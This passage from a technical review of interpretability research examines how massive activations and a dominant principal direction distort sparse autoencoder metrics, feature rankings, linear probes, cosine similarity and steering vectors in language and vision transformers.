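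Content FVU also improves in every model tested, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. When the SAE's output replaces the real activations, Qwen's prediction loss rises by 0.065 nats with bypass and 0.115 without it. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but reducing the SAE to 63 active features to compensate keeps 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

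Qwen gains so much because its SAE used so many of its active features on PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen use about 63 of their 64 active features on PC1-aligned directions. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2's SAE uses about three this way and Qwen's uses 27. For most models, then, a dominant direction badly distorts the score and the ranking but reduces the SAE's accuracy on the content only slightly. A model trained without massive activations would presumably show a similarly small gain in that accuracy, unless its content is also easier to separate.

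Bypass does not make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. The rate is 44–68% with bypass, and GPT-2's figure drops slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%. Short training may explain some of the remaining instability. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million distinct tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion and found that about 75% of features in their GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared in another run at the same cosine threshold. Gerasimov's group used a different layer and dictionary size, so the comparison is only suggestive. More training did not remove the instability entirely, since about 8% of features still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens.

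After the correction, automated interpretability scores rose in two models and fell in two others. To produce these scores, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions, the average score of the top 100 features rose from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's tiles fire almost only on the special token that begins each text, which makes them easy to describe and may explain the model's high score before the correction.

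The scores of randomly chosen features changed far less, going from 0.75 before bypass to 0.76 after in GPT-2. Bypass therefore mostly replaces unreadable features at the top of the list with ordinary ones, and does little to make the ordinary features more readable.

### A steering test

A ranking is more useful if its top features let an analyst change the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tested this with subject–verb agreement. They made two altered versions of sentences in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". The first switches the subject between singular and plural, so the other verb becomes correct. The second changes a different noun, so the verb should stay the same. From each ranking's top 50, they picked the five features that best shifted the choice of verb and copied those features' values from the altered sentence into the original. An edit succeeds if copying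 from the first version flips the verb and copying from the second does not.

| Model | Standard ranking | Without PC1-aligned features | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

With PC1-aligned features excluded, doubling the size of the edit raised the success rate to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, while the standard ranking stayed below 1% in all three. A single feature worked almost as well as five, so the test depends on whether the top 50 features include one for grammatical number. In Gemma, they do without any correction.

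The benefit does not carry over to every task. Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on indirect-object identification, where the model must predict which of two people receives something. Leaving out PC1-aligned features raised success from 0.4% to 12.3% in GPT-2, but in the seven other models success stayed below 4% with every ranking.

### Cheaper corrections

The simplest correction is to leave the SAE as it is and drop features from the ranking if their alignment with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of live features. After filtering, the top 50 features recur about as often as the top 50 with bypass and steer about as well, as the tables above show. This is enough for someone who only wants a reliable list of important features.

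Dropping the first token of each text works when the massive activations occur only there. It cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to about 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2, excluding the first position from the ranking, without retraining the SAE, raises top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70%. But PC1 still holds 92% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B after the first token is dropped, because later tokens have massive activations too. The result for Llama also depends on using its special start token, since without it PC1 still holds 91% of the variance after the first position is dropped.

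Norm filtering removes every token whose vector is unusually long, wherever it occurs. Whitening keeps all tokens and rescales the principal components:

*y* = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ(*x* − μ)

The columns of V are the principal components and Λ holds their variances. Delisle and Tan add a small constant to each variance so that the weakest directions do not become pure noise. They compared these methods on reconstruction, using a smaller test set than before:

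| Training method | Content FVU, GPT-2 | Content FVU, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 0.323 |
| PC1 bypass, 64 coefficients in total | 0.134 | 0.202 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.196 |
| Each token's vector normalized | 0.138 | 0.474 |
| Norm filtering, tested on all tokens | 76.9 | 253 |

An FVU above 1 is worse than always predicting the mean, so an SAE trained with norm filtering fails on the tokens excluded from its training. Anyone who inserts it into the model has to leave those tokens unchanged. On the remaining tokens, it matches bypass in GPT-2 but is worse than the standard SAE in Qwen (0.343 compared with 0.278).

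Whitening does about as well as bypass on content, but it more than doubles Qwen's total FVU because training no longer rewards the SAE for reconstructing PC1 so precisely. In earlier work, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy of classifiers that use a single SAE feature rose by about 7%, from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK, while explained variance fell by about 5%. They interpreted the drop as a small loss of fidelity, but since PC1 dominates the variance in both models, part of the loss may lie along PC1, where it matters little for content. Whitening is not a general fix, because two measures of how cleanly features separate concepts improved strongly for ReLU SAEs but not significantly for TopK.

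### Released dictionaries

Most researchers use SAEs that others have trained, and the preprocessing used for many of these avoids the most severe distortion. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several public collections. The median is 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, though the ratio reaches 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. The median for Gemma Scope 2 is 2.1. A ratio near 1 means only that total FVU accurately reflects how much content variance the SAE leaves unexplained, which is still 32–44% for the Llama Scope SAEs.

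OpenAI's SAEs normalize each token's vector, so an extreme token weighs no more than any other. For one of these SAEs, the ratio is 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the normalized ones. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a similar approach to train one SAE on several layers, and also divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its normalized vector. Normalization fixes the score but does not by itself produce a better SAE, as the table above shows.

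*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes SAEs trained with norm filtering and notes that extreme activations occur most often at the first token, but it doesn't give the filter's cutoff. On all tokens, the median ratio for the six SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested is 98.8. In the early and middle layers, excluding tokens whose activation norms are more than five times the median removes 0.8% of tokens and lowers the ratio to about 1.03. A user who doesn't know about the filter could easily run these SAEs on tokens they weren't trained to reconstruct.

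Text length also matters. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, the ratio is 8.1 on 128-token texts and 1.5 on 2,049-token texts, because first tokens are rarer in longer texts. Delisle and Tan cut their texts at 128 tokens, and the average in one of their GPT-2 samples was 77. If one token in 1,024 were a first token instead of one in 77, PC1's share of the variance in GPT-2 would fall from 97% to a little under 70%. The figures for GPT-2 and Llama are therefore probably close to a worst case.

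### Dense features as real structure

Dense SAE features, which activate on more than 10% of tokens, are not necessarily by-products of a dominant direction. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features come from the SAE training method. They removed the directions of all dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's residual stream.

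Many dense features have a recognizable function. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some help regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is, and some promote words that begin with a certain letter. They tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because an SAE feature cannot be negative and so can represent only one direction along a line. One such pair reconstructs most of PC1, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not readily interpret that pair. Other dense features are largely unrelated to the top principal components. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

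PC1 is also real structure, even if the tiles are arbitrary. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 component with the overall average, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for the token's position in the text left both losses almost unchanged. In these two models, PC1 does little more than mark the first token, so setting it aside discards almost no information about the text. In Qwen, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the average for the position, so more depends on which tokens have the extreme values. A model trained without massive activations might not need the PC1 pair, but it would still have to track position and regulate its confidence, so an SAE trained on it should still find dense features.

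## Do sparse autoencoders find better features in models without outliers?

Only a handful of studies allow a comparison of SAEs on models with and without outliers, and none shows a clear improvement in the features. The closest match is in vision, where Delisle and Tan compared DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, with a version pretrained with register tokens. The register version has no dominant direction, so its total FVU is an accurate score, but the SAE leaves more of the content unexplained than it does for the original. For language models, the evidence comes from ordinary models and layers that happen to have weaker outliers.

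### Registers in DINOv2

Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 8 of the base-sized models, with 6,144 features and an average of 32 active per image patch. They left the register tokens out of the data, so extreme values that have moved into registers no longer affect the scores.

They also moved the outliers without retraining the model, using a method from Jiang and colleagues (2025). They ran 32 images through ordinary DINOv2 and selected the patches whose vectors were more than ten times the median length. They ranked the MLP neurons by their activity on those patches and redirected either the top 2 or the top 50 to an added register token. This test-time register separates the effect of moving the outliers from the effect of pretraining with registers.

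| Condition | PC1's share of the model's variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Cross-seed sharing | Median best-match cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINOv2 | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 | 28.8% | 0.395 |
| Ordinary DINOv2, SAE with PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.333 | 16.6% | 0.419 |
| Test-time register, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 | 25.3% | 0.453 |
| Test-time register, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 | 13.8% | 0.466 |
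| Pretrained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 | 15.9% | 0.479 |

The SAE for the register model looks about 33 times worse on total FVU than the one for ordinary DINOv2. Most of that gap disappears when PC1 is excluded, but content FVU is still 29% higher. Using a 50-neuron test-time register with the original weights produces most of the same increase. Pretraining with registers therefore doesn't seem to have given the SAE cleaner features to find. The scores changed mainly because the patches no longer contained extreme values.

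The register model's higher content FVU does not prove that it is harder to decompose, because the two models have different variance to explain. In ordinary DINOv2, the extreme patches may also differ from other patches in directions outside PC1, and that variance counts as content. Suppose the extreme patches supply a quarter of the content variance, and the SAE leaves 5% of that quarter unexplained and 44.1% of the rest, the same share as in the register model. The overall content FVU would then be 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.441 = 0.343, which matches the ordinary model's score, even though ordinary patches would be equally hard to reconstruct in both models.

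That split is made up, and Delisle and Tan give no separate DINOv2 score for ordinary patches. Their separate scores for ordinary tokens in language models offer this explanation little support. Leaving out the extreme tokens changed the standard SAE's content FVU by less than 4% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered content FVU from 0.323 to 0.278, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

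The two measures of reproducibility also move in opposite directions. The register model's dictionary has fewer features with a close match in another run, but its typical feature has a somewhat better match. This can happen because sharing is the percentage of features whose best match has a cosine above 0.7, while the median is taken over the best-match cosines of all features. If five features have best matches of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, sharing is 40% and the median is 0.4. If the best matches are instead 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, sharing falls to 20% but the median rises to 0.5.

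PC1 bypass, which hides the dominant direction from the SAE, causes almost the same fall in sharing in the unchanged model, so the fall isn't specific to registers either. Hiding a random direction leaves sharing at 28.5%. Some of the matches in ordinary DINOv2 may come from PC1 itself. If two features each have a squared cosine of 0.7 with PC1 and point the same way along it, PC1 alone contributes 0.7 to the cosine between them, so they could pass the threshold while having little else in common. Delisle and Tan don't report how many DINOv2 features are this closely aligned with PC1.

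The image set is also very small. The SAEs trained on 512 images from CIFAR-100, which gave about 131,000 patches, or roughly 21 for every feature in the dictionary. Training used each patch about 300 times. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, so each patch covers about 2×2 original pixels. The differences in content FVU between the main conditions are much larger than the variation across the three SAE runs, but a larger and more detailed image set could change them. Low sharing in every condition may partly reflect the lack of data.

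### Registers in DINOv2-small

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 8 of DINOv2-small, with and without registers, using ImageNet photographs. The SAE trained on all tokens of the register model explained 80.9% of the variance, more than any of their other SAEs. They suggest that including register tokens makes the activations easier to model. This seems to be the opposite of what Delisle and Tan found. In their test, the SAE explained 98.7% of the total variance in the ordinary model and only 57.2% in the register model.

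The results need not conflict, because the 80.9% covers patches and register tokens together. Extreme values in the registers can inflate explained variance just as those in patches do. For example, if register tokens supplied half the variance and the SAE reconstructed them perfectly, explaining 62% of the patch variance would be enough to reach 81% overall. Varma and colleagues also did not separate PC1 from the rest.

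The ordinary small model probably has much weaker outliers than the base model. If PC1 held 96% of its variance, an SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 96%, but the SAE for this model explained less than 80.9%. Varma and colleagues defined outliers as the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors, a rule that selects the same number of patches even if none is extreme. Varma and colleagues may therefore have compared two models that both lack a strongly dominant direction.

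The ordinary model's SAE did best on another of their measures, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of a vector, so a few long register vectors cannot dominate it. This result is some evidence that the register tokens raised the variance score without making the patches easier to reconstruct.

Varma and colleagues mainly wanted to know what the two kinds of token contain, so they had a vision-language model describe the image patches that most activate each feature. Features from register tokens seemed to represent high-level concepts, while those from outlier patches mostly represented background and texture. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.2%, compared with 0.3% for outlier features.

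However, removing the five least active register features caused almost the same drop, 47.1%. This may be partly because the two groups of features overlap. The reconstruction results specify six active features per token, and any two groups of five out of six share at least four. Varma and colleagues instead suggest that the damage depends on how many registers are disrupted. Replacing one of the four registers with its average had almost no effect, but replacing a second caused a drop of about 50%. After that, the same five features dominated regardless of the image. This looks more like the failure of a general mechanism than the loss of particular concepts, so it is weak evidence that registers contain better features.

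### Hiding the dominant direction from the SAE

PC1 bypass offers the most tightly controlled comparison for language models because it removes only the dominant direction from the SAE's input and keeps the model, text and SAE settings the same. Bypass repairs the ranking of features, but it does little to make them more useful for classification. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 SAE features to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions in four datasets. Averaged over the datasets, bypass changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all eight models tested, from −0.31 in GPT-2 to +0.95 in Pythia-1.4B.

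Bypass helps more with crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one dictionary for two sets of activations so that an analyst can compare them. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B:

| Pair | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 0.366 | 0.275 |
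| Two copies, with PC1 doubled in one | 3.7% | 83.0% | 0.445 | 0.305 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% | 0.350 | 0.274 |
| Training step 71,000 and the final model | 2.7% | 93.0% | 0.356 | 0.283 |

Content FVU falls by 21–31%, compared with only 1.6% for an ordinary SAE on the same model. Bypassing a random direction does not produce comparable gains. Even here, sharing across the whole dictionary changes by only a few points, and falls in two of the four pairs. The result also matters for comparing an ordinary model with an outlier-free one, because a crosscoder is an obvious tool for that, and the ordinary model's dominant direction would distort the crosscoder's dictionary.

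Bypass cannot show what a model would learn without massive activations, because the model under study still uses them and its other features developed alongside them.

### Ordinary models with weaker outliers

The most important SAE features are more reproducible in language models where the first principal component (PC1) dominates the activations less. Across ten models, Delisle and Tan found a correlation of −0.93 between PC1's share of the variance and top-50 sharing. The two Gemma-2 models, where PC1's share is smallest, are little affected.

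The correlation mostly reflects a gap between two groups of models. Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Pythia-70M have PC1 shares between 69% and 82%. Six of the others have shares between 93% and 99.9%, and among these six, Delisle and Tan's figures give a correlation of only about −0.06. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B have nearly the same PC1 share, but top-50 sharing is far higher in Llama. The position of the extreme tokens may matter more than the exact share, since the Llama features that reconstruct PC1 activate almost only on the start token.

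A weaker dominant direction goes with a more reliable list of important features, but not with a more reproducible dictionary as a whole. Across the nine models that have both figures, the share of dictionary features that recur has a correlation of about −0.03 with PC1's share. A smaller share of features recurs in both Gemma models than in Pythia-1.4B or Llama-3.1-8B.

Even the link with the top 50 may not be causal, because these models also differ in size, architecture, tokenizer and training data. Size seems to affect reconstruction. In the Pythia family, content FVU rises from 0.149 at 160 million parameters to 0.227 at 1.4 billion and 0.284 at 6.9 billion, while PC1's share stays between 93% and 96%. Every SAE could use only 64 features per token, which may be too few for the larger models.

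PC1's share also depends on how the analyst prepares the text. In Gemma-2-2B, it falls from 76.5% to 8.8% when the tokenizer omits its special start token. Gemma's outliers are thus largely confined to one token per text, and a model can look strongly affected by massive activations under one setup and almost free of them under another.

### Layers of the same model

Comparing layers within one model removes the differences in training data and size. At each of three layers of Pythia-1.4B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 23, Delisle and Tan trained standard and bypass SAEs from two random starts:

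| Layer | PC1's share | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass | Whole-dictionary sharing, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 14% | 68% | 30.0% |
| 12 | 93.0% | 8% | 92% | 63.2% |
| 23 | 11.1% | 96% | 92% | 64.6% |

Layer 23, the final layer, has no dominant direction and no problem with its feature ranking. Bypass does not help there, which is further evidence that PC1 causes the ranking problem at layers 3 and 12. But the dictionary as a whole is hardly more reproducible at layer 23 than at layer 12. Reproducibility differs much more between layers 3 and 12, which have almost the same PC1 share. Something about a layer's depth other than its PC1 share must therefore affect how consistently an SAE finds the same features.

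The SAE at the final layer also disrupts the model more. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction gives a prediction loss of 3.67 nats, compared with 3.23 for the SAE at layer 12. This may have nothing to do with outliers, because no later block can correct an error in the last layer. Layers hold different kinds of information, so comparing them is useful for checking the ranking problem but much less useful for judging which features are better.

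### Successive generations of a model

Comparisons between model generations control for even less. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand SAE features from six vision transformers, including DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. DINOv3 has register tokens but still has constant offsets. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature, then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, DINOv3 scored 79.6 and DINOv2 scored 71.

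This difference probably has little to do with outliers. Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training objective explicitly promotes local features, and features concentrated in a small part of the image were easier to locate across all six models. An older supervised model of the same size scored 86, higher than either.

The study is more useful for interpreting the fall in sharing in the register test, because it shows that a dictionary can become less reproducible without becoming less readable. People located DINOv3's features more easily than DINOv2's, but fewer of them were reproducible. At a looser cosine threshold of 0.5, 50.7% had a match in a second SAE, compared with 83.7% for DINOv2. Restricting the analysis to reproducible features changed neither model's score by more than about one point.

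Qwen's language models allow a similar comparison. Qwen3 uses ordinary softmax attention without an output gate. Qwen3.5 follows the hybrid design of Qwen3-Next, in which most layers use linear attention without softmax and the rest use gated attention, which should reduce both attention sinks and massive activations.

The training notes in *Qwen-Scope* are consistent with that expectation. The extreme activations that the Qwen team filtered out occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, which use ungated softmax attention. But the notes give no counts, and they do not list Qwen3-30B-A3B among the worst cases even though it uses the same type of attention, so attention type may explain only part of the difference.

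The released SAEs would support a fairly close comparison between the two series:

| Qwen3 model | Qwen3.5 model | Residual-stream dimensions | SAE features | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2B | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| 8B | 9B | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| 30B-A3B | 35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 or 100, respectively |

*Qwen-Scope* does not make this comparison in its training notes. It reports that almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead features, but the Qwen team trained them with AuxK, which reduces dead features, so this is weak evidence about whether one series is easier to decompose. Delisle and Tan tested only the SAEs for Qwen3-8B. After they excluded the extreme tokens, the SAEs with 50 active features had a content FVU of 0.247 at layer 7, 0.337 at layer 18 and 0.308 at layer 30. The same scores for Qwen3.5-9B would help with the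 comparison, although the two models also differ in training and number of layers.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate collection of SAEs trained only on Qwen3, using the instruction-tuned 1.7B, 4B and 8B models. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction harmed predictions much more at layers 2–4 than in the first two layers, and the damage gradually shrank in later layers. Explained variance remained substantial throughout. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that features are more mixed in these early layers. A dominant direction could also produce high explained variance alongside poor predictions, and separating out PC1 would help distinguish the two explanations.

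### Comparisons that are still missing

No published work appears to compare SAEs on language models trained with and without gated attention but otherwise matched, or on models trained with Muon and with Adam. Ruan and colleagues come closest on the optimizer. They compare Muon, Adam and SGD under matched architectures and training budgets, but their evidence concerns robustness, transfer and linear probes.

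Softpick models are also promising subjects because Zuhri and colleagues trained matched softmax versions. GPT-OSS is less suitable for isolating the effect of outliers because it has no otherwise identical version with standard softmax. An unusually good or bad SAE could therefore be due to any part of the model's design or training.

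## Do linear probes gain from the absence of outliers?

Outliers can make a linear probe harder to fit, but they cannot reduce the information that a well-fitted probe can decode. Training a model without outliers should therefore clearly help only when researchers train probes on raw activations.

### Why a probe can ignore outliers

A linear probe computes a score from an activation vector *x*:

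score = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*

Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. For a yes-or-no property, a positive score means yes. Barez and colleagues list several uses for linear probes, from locating the layer that handles a task to detecting latent behaviours.

Now change the coordinates to *x*′ = A*x* + *c*, where A is any invertible matrix. This covers rotating the activations, rescaling single coordinates and subtracting the mean. A probe with weights *w*′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ*w* and offset *b*′ = *b* − *w*′ᵀ*c* gives

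*w*′ᵀ*x*′ + *b*′ = *w*ᵀA⁻¹A*x* + *w*′ᵀ*c* + *b* − *w*′ᵀ*c* = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*

Every probe on the old coordinates therefore has an exact equivalent on the new ones, and the best fit makes the same predictions in both. If one coordinate becomes 1,000 times larger, dividing its weight by 1,000 keeps the probe's output the same. *HalluTracer* (2026) uses this equivalence to convert probes fitted on rescaled activations back to the original coordinates.

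The argument requires a best fit to exist. When a probe can separate the training examples perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite optimum exists. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports perfect separation for all 148 concepts tested. In such cases, gradient training moves the weights towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Margins are distances, so they depend on the scale of each coordinate. *RAPTOR* (2026) restores a finite solution by penalising squared weights, but that penalty also depends on scale.

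### Where outliers interfere with fitting

A penalty on squared weights favours coordinates with large values. To contribute 1 to the score, a coordinate with a typical value of 0.1 needs a weight of 10, which adds 100 to the sum of squared weights. An outlier coordinate with a typical value of 50 needs a weight of only 0.02, which adds 0.0004. A penalized probe may therefore rely on the outlier even when the small coordinate predicts the label better.

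Unequal scales also slow training. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 10,000 and 1, and an analyst fits a probe by gradient descent on half the squared error. A step size of 1/10,000 suits the large coordinate, but the error in the small coordinate's weight then shrinks by only 0.01% per step. Removing 90% of that error takes about 23,000 steps. If the analyst stops earlier, the information in the small coordinate will seem to be missing.

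Standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, fixes both problems when the outliers lie along single coordinates. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) standardized activations because the variances of single coordinates differed substantially between layers, which could make comparisons across layers unreliable. They note that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations, so some published differences between layers may partly reflect how well the probes were fitted.

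Standardization does not remove a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates, because the coordinates have similar standard deviations and dividing by them changes little. OrthoAdam models may have such a direction, so probing them could require whitening even without outlier coordinates.

### Probes on matched models

No published work seems to have compared probes on otherwise matched language models trained with and without Softpick, OrthoAdam or Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied gated attention in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model. After standardizing each coordinate of the attention output, they found that the variance was spread over more directions after the gate than before it. That should make a probe easier to fit, but it does not mean that the gated output contains more linearly readable information.

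The Muon-trained image models that Ruan and colleagues tested also did better when adapted to new classification tasks with linear probes. This is weak evidence about outliers, because switching to Muon alone does not remove them.

In vision, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, trained three kinds of model with and without register tokens. Their results for DINOv2 were:

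| Test | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, linear probe | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| Segmentation on ADE20k, linear probe (higher is better) | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Depth error on NYUd, linear probe (lower is better) | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| Finding objects on VOC 2007 without labels | 35.3 | 55.4 |

Linear probes improve only slightly, while object discovery improves by 20 points. The object-discovery method, LOST, compares patches by the dot products of their features, which a few very long vectors can distort. The gain depends on the model. LOST did slightly worse on OpenCLIP with registers (37.1) than without them (38.8).

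Registers also preserve some information that later correction could not recover. In a large DINOv2 model without registers, a probe identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time for normal patches but only 22.8% for outlier patches. The model apparently overwrote local details in the outlier patches to store information about the whole image. A probe on one outlier patch identified the aircraft model in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal patch. But outliers make up only about 2% of patches, and registers hardly changed what probes could read from the rest.

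The information about the whole image moves from the outlier patches to the registers. In another aircraft test, a probe scored 73.3% on an outlier patch and 71.1% on the register that replaced it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that registers added after training also match outlier patches on linear probing. A probe that reads only image patches would miss this information in a model with registers.

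### Cosine similarity

Measures of distance and angle have no weights to adjust, so they are much more sensitive to outliers than probes are. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖)

Suppose that, across a large text, the first coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second, which represents the content of interest, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Tokens A = (105, 2) and B = (95, 2) have the same second coordinate, while C = (105, −2) has the opposite value.

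| Treatment | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Mean subtracted | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| Standardized | 0.88 | −0.88 |

Without any correction, all three tokens look the same. Subtracting the mean makes the comparison worse, because A now looks closer to C as the first coordinate still varies ten times as much as the second. Standardization gives the right answer. A probe with weights (0, 1) would read the content correctly in all three cases.

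In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity in early language models. They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the similarity over random pairs of words. In GPT-2's final layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of the average cosine similarity, and in one layer of XLNet a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. When they removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones.

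Standardization brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word meaning in almost every layer. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates vary widely. Timkey and van Schijndel still argued that the most fruitful next step would be to build models that don't need this correction.

No one appears to have repeated their coordinate-by-coordinate analysis on current models, but two recent papers report related measurements. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate holds about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.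 The second paper subtracted the mean first, so its analysis would miss a constant offset that dominates raw cosine similarity. The distortion may therefore be mild in some current models and severe in others.

Standardization also has limits. If one coordinate reaches 2,400 on one token in a thousand and is zero otherwise, its standardized value on that token is still about 32. Two such tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.57 even if their 767 ordinary coordinates were unrelated. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes how standardized similarities bunch near zero, so noise can easily change which items rank as most similar. A model trained without outliers would have this second problem too.

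### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that an analyst adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the analyst sets its length relative to the typical length of an activation, massive activations can make it far too long. Suppose one token in 77 has one coordinate of 2,400, and all other coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. In a 768-dimensional stream, an ordinary activation has a length of about 28, but the root-mean-square length over all tokens is 275. A steering vector with 10% of that length would be about as long as an ordinary activation.

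Activation length seems to matter more for fluency than for meaning. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that changing an activation's length but not its direction had little effect on task performance and a large effect on perplexity. Adding an overlong vector also changes the direction, so it could harm both task performance and fluency. Using the median length avoids this problem, so removing massive activations through training would be convenient but not necessary.

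### What a probe loses without the dominant direction

In the text-classification tests by Delisle and Tan, hiding PC1 from the SAE barely changed accuracy. They also trained probes on the full activations, with and without PC1, again averaging over up to 64 tokens of each text. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks:

| Model | 20 features, standard SAE | 20 features, PC1 bypass | Full activation | PC1 removed | PC1 alone |
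|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8% | 79.7% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.9% | 79.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 79.3% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 80.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |

Probes using PC1 alone do little better than random guessing, which would score about 35% if the classes were equally common. Probes therefore don't need PC1 for these tasks, and including it doesn't hurt their accuracy. Bypass did help, however, in two of the eight models when the probe used only the last token of each text. It raised accuracy from 55.9% to 61.8% in Pythia-160M and from 67.7% to 69.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the other six models, accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points.

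Other properties do depend on PC1. Delisle and Tan also fitted linear regressions to predict the logarithm of a token's position. Removing PC1 lowered the share of variance explained from 0.99 to 0.83 in GPT-2 and from 0.97 to 0.68 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the share explained for surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the next token is, from 0.55 to 0.19. The drop probably occurs because PC1 marks the start token in that model, and the first word of a text is hard to predict.

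### Outlier dimensions can carry information

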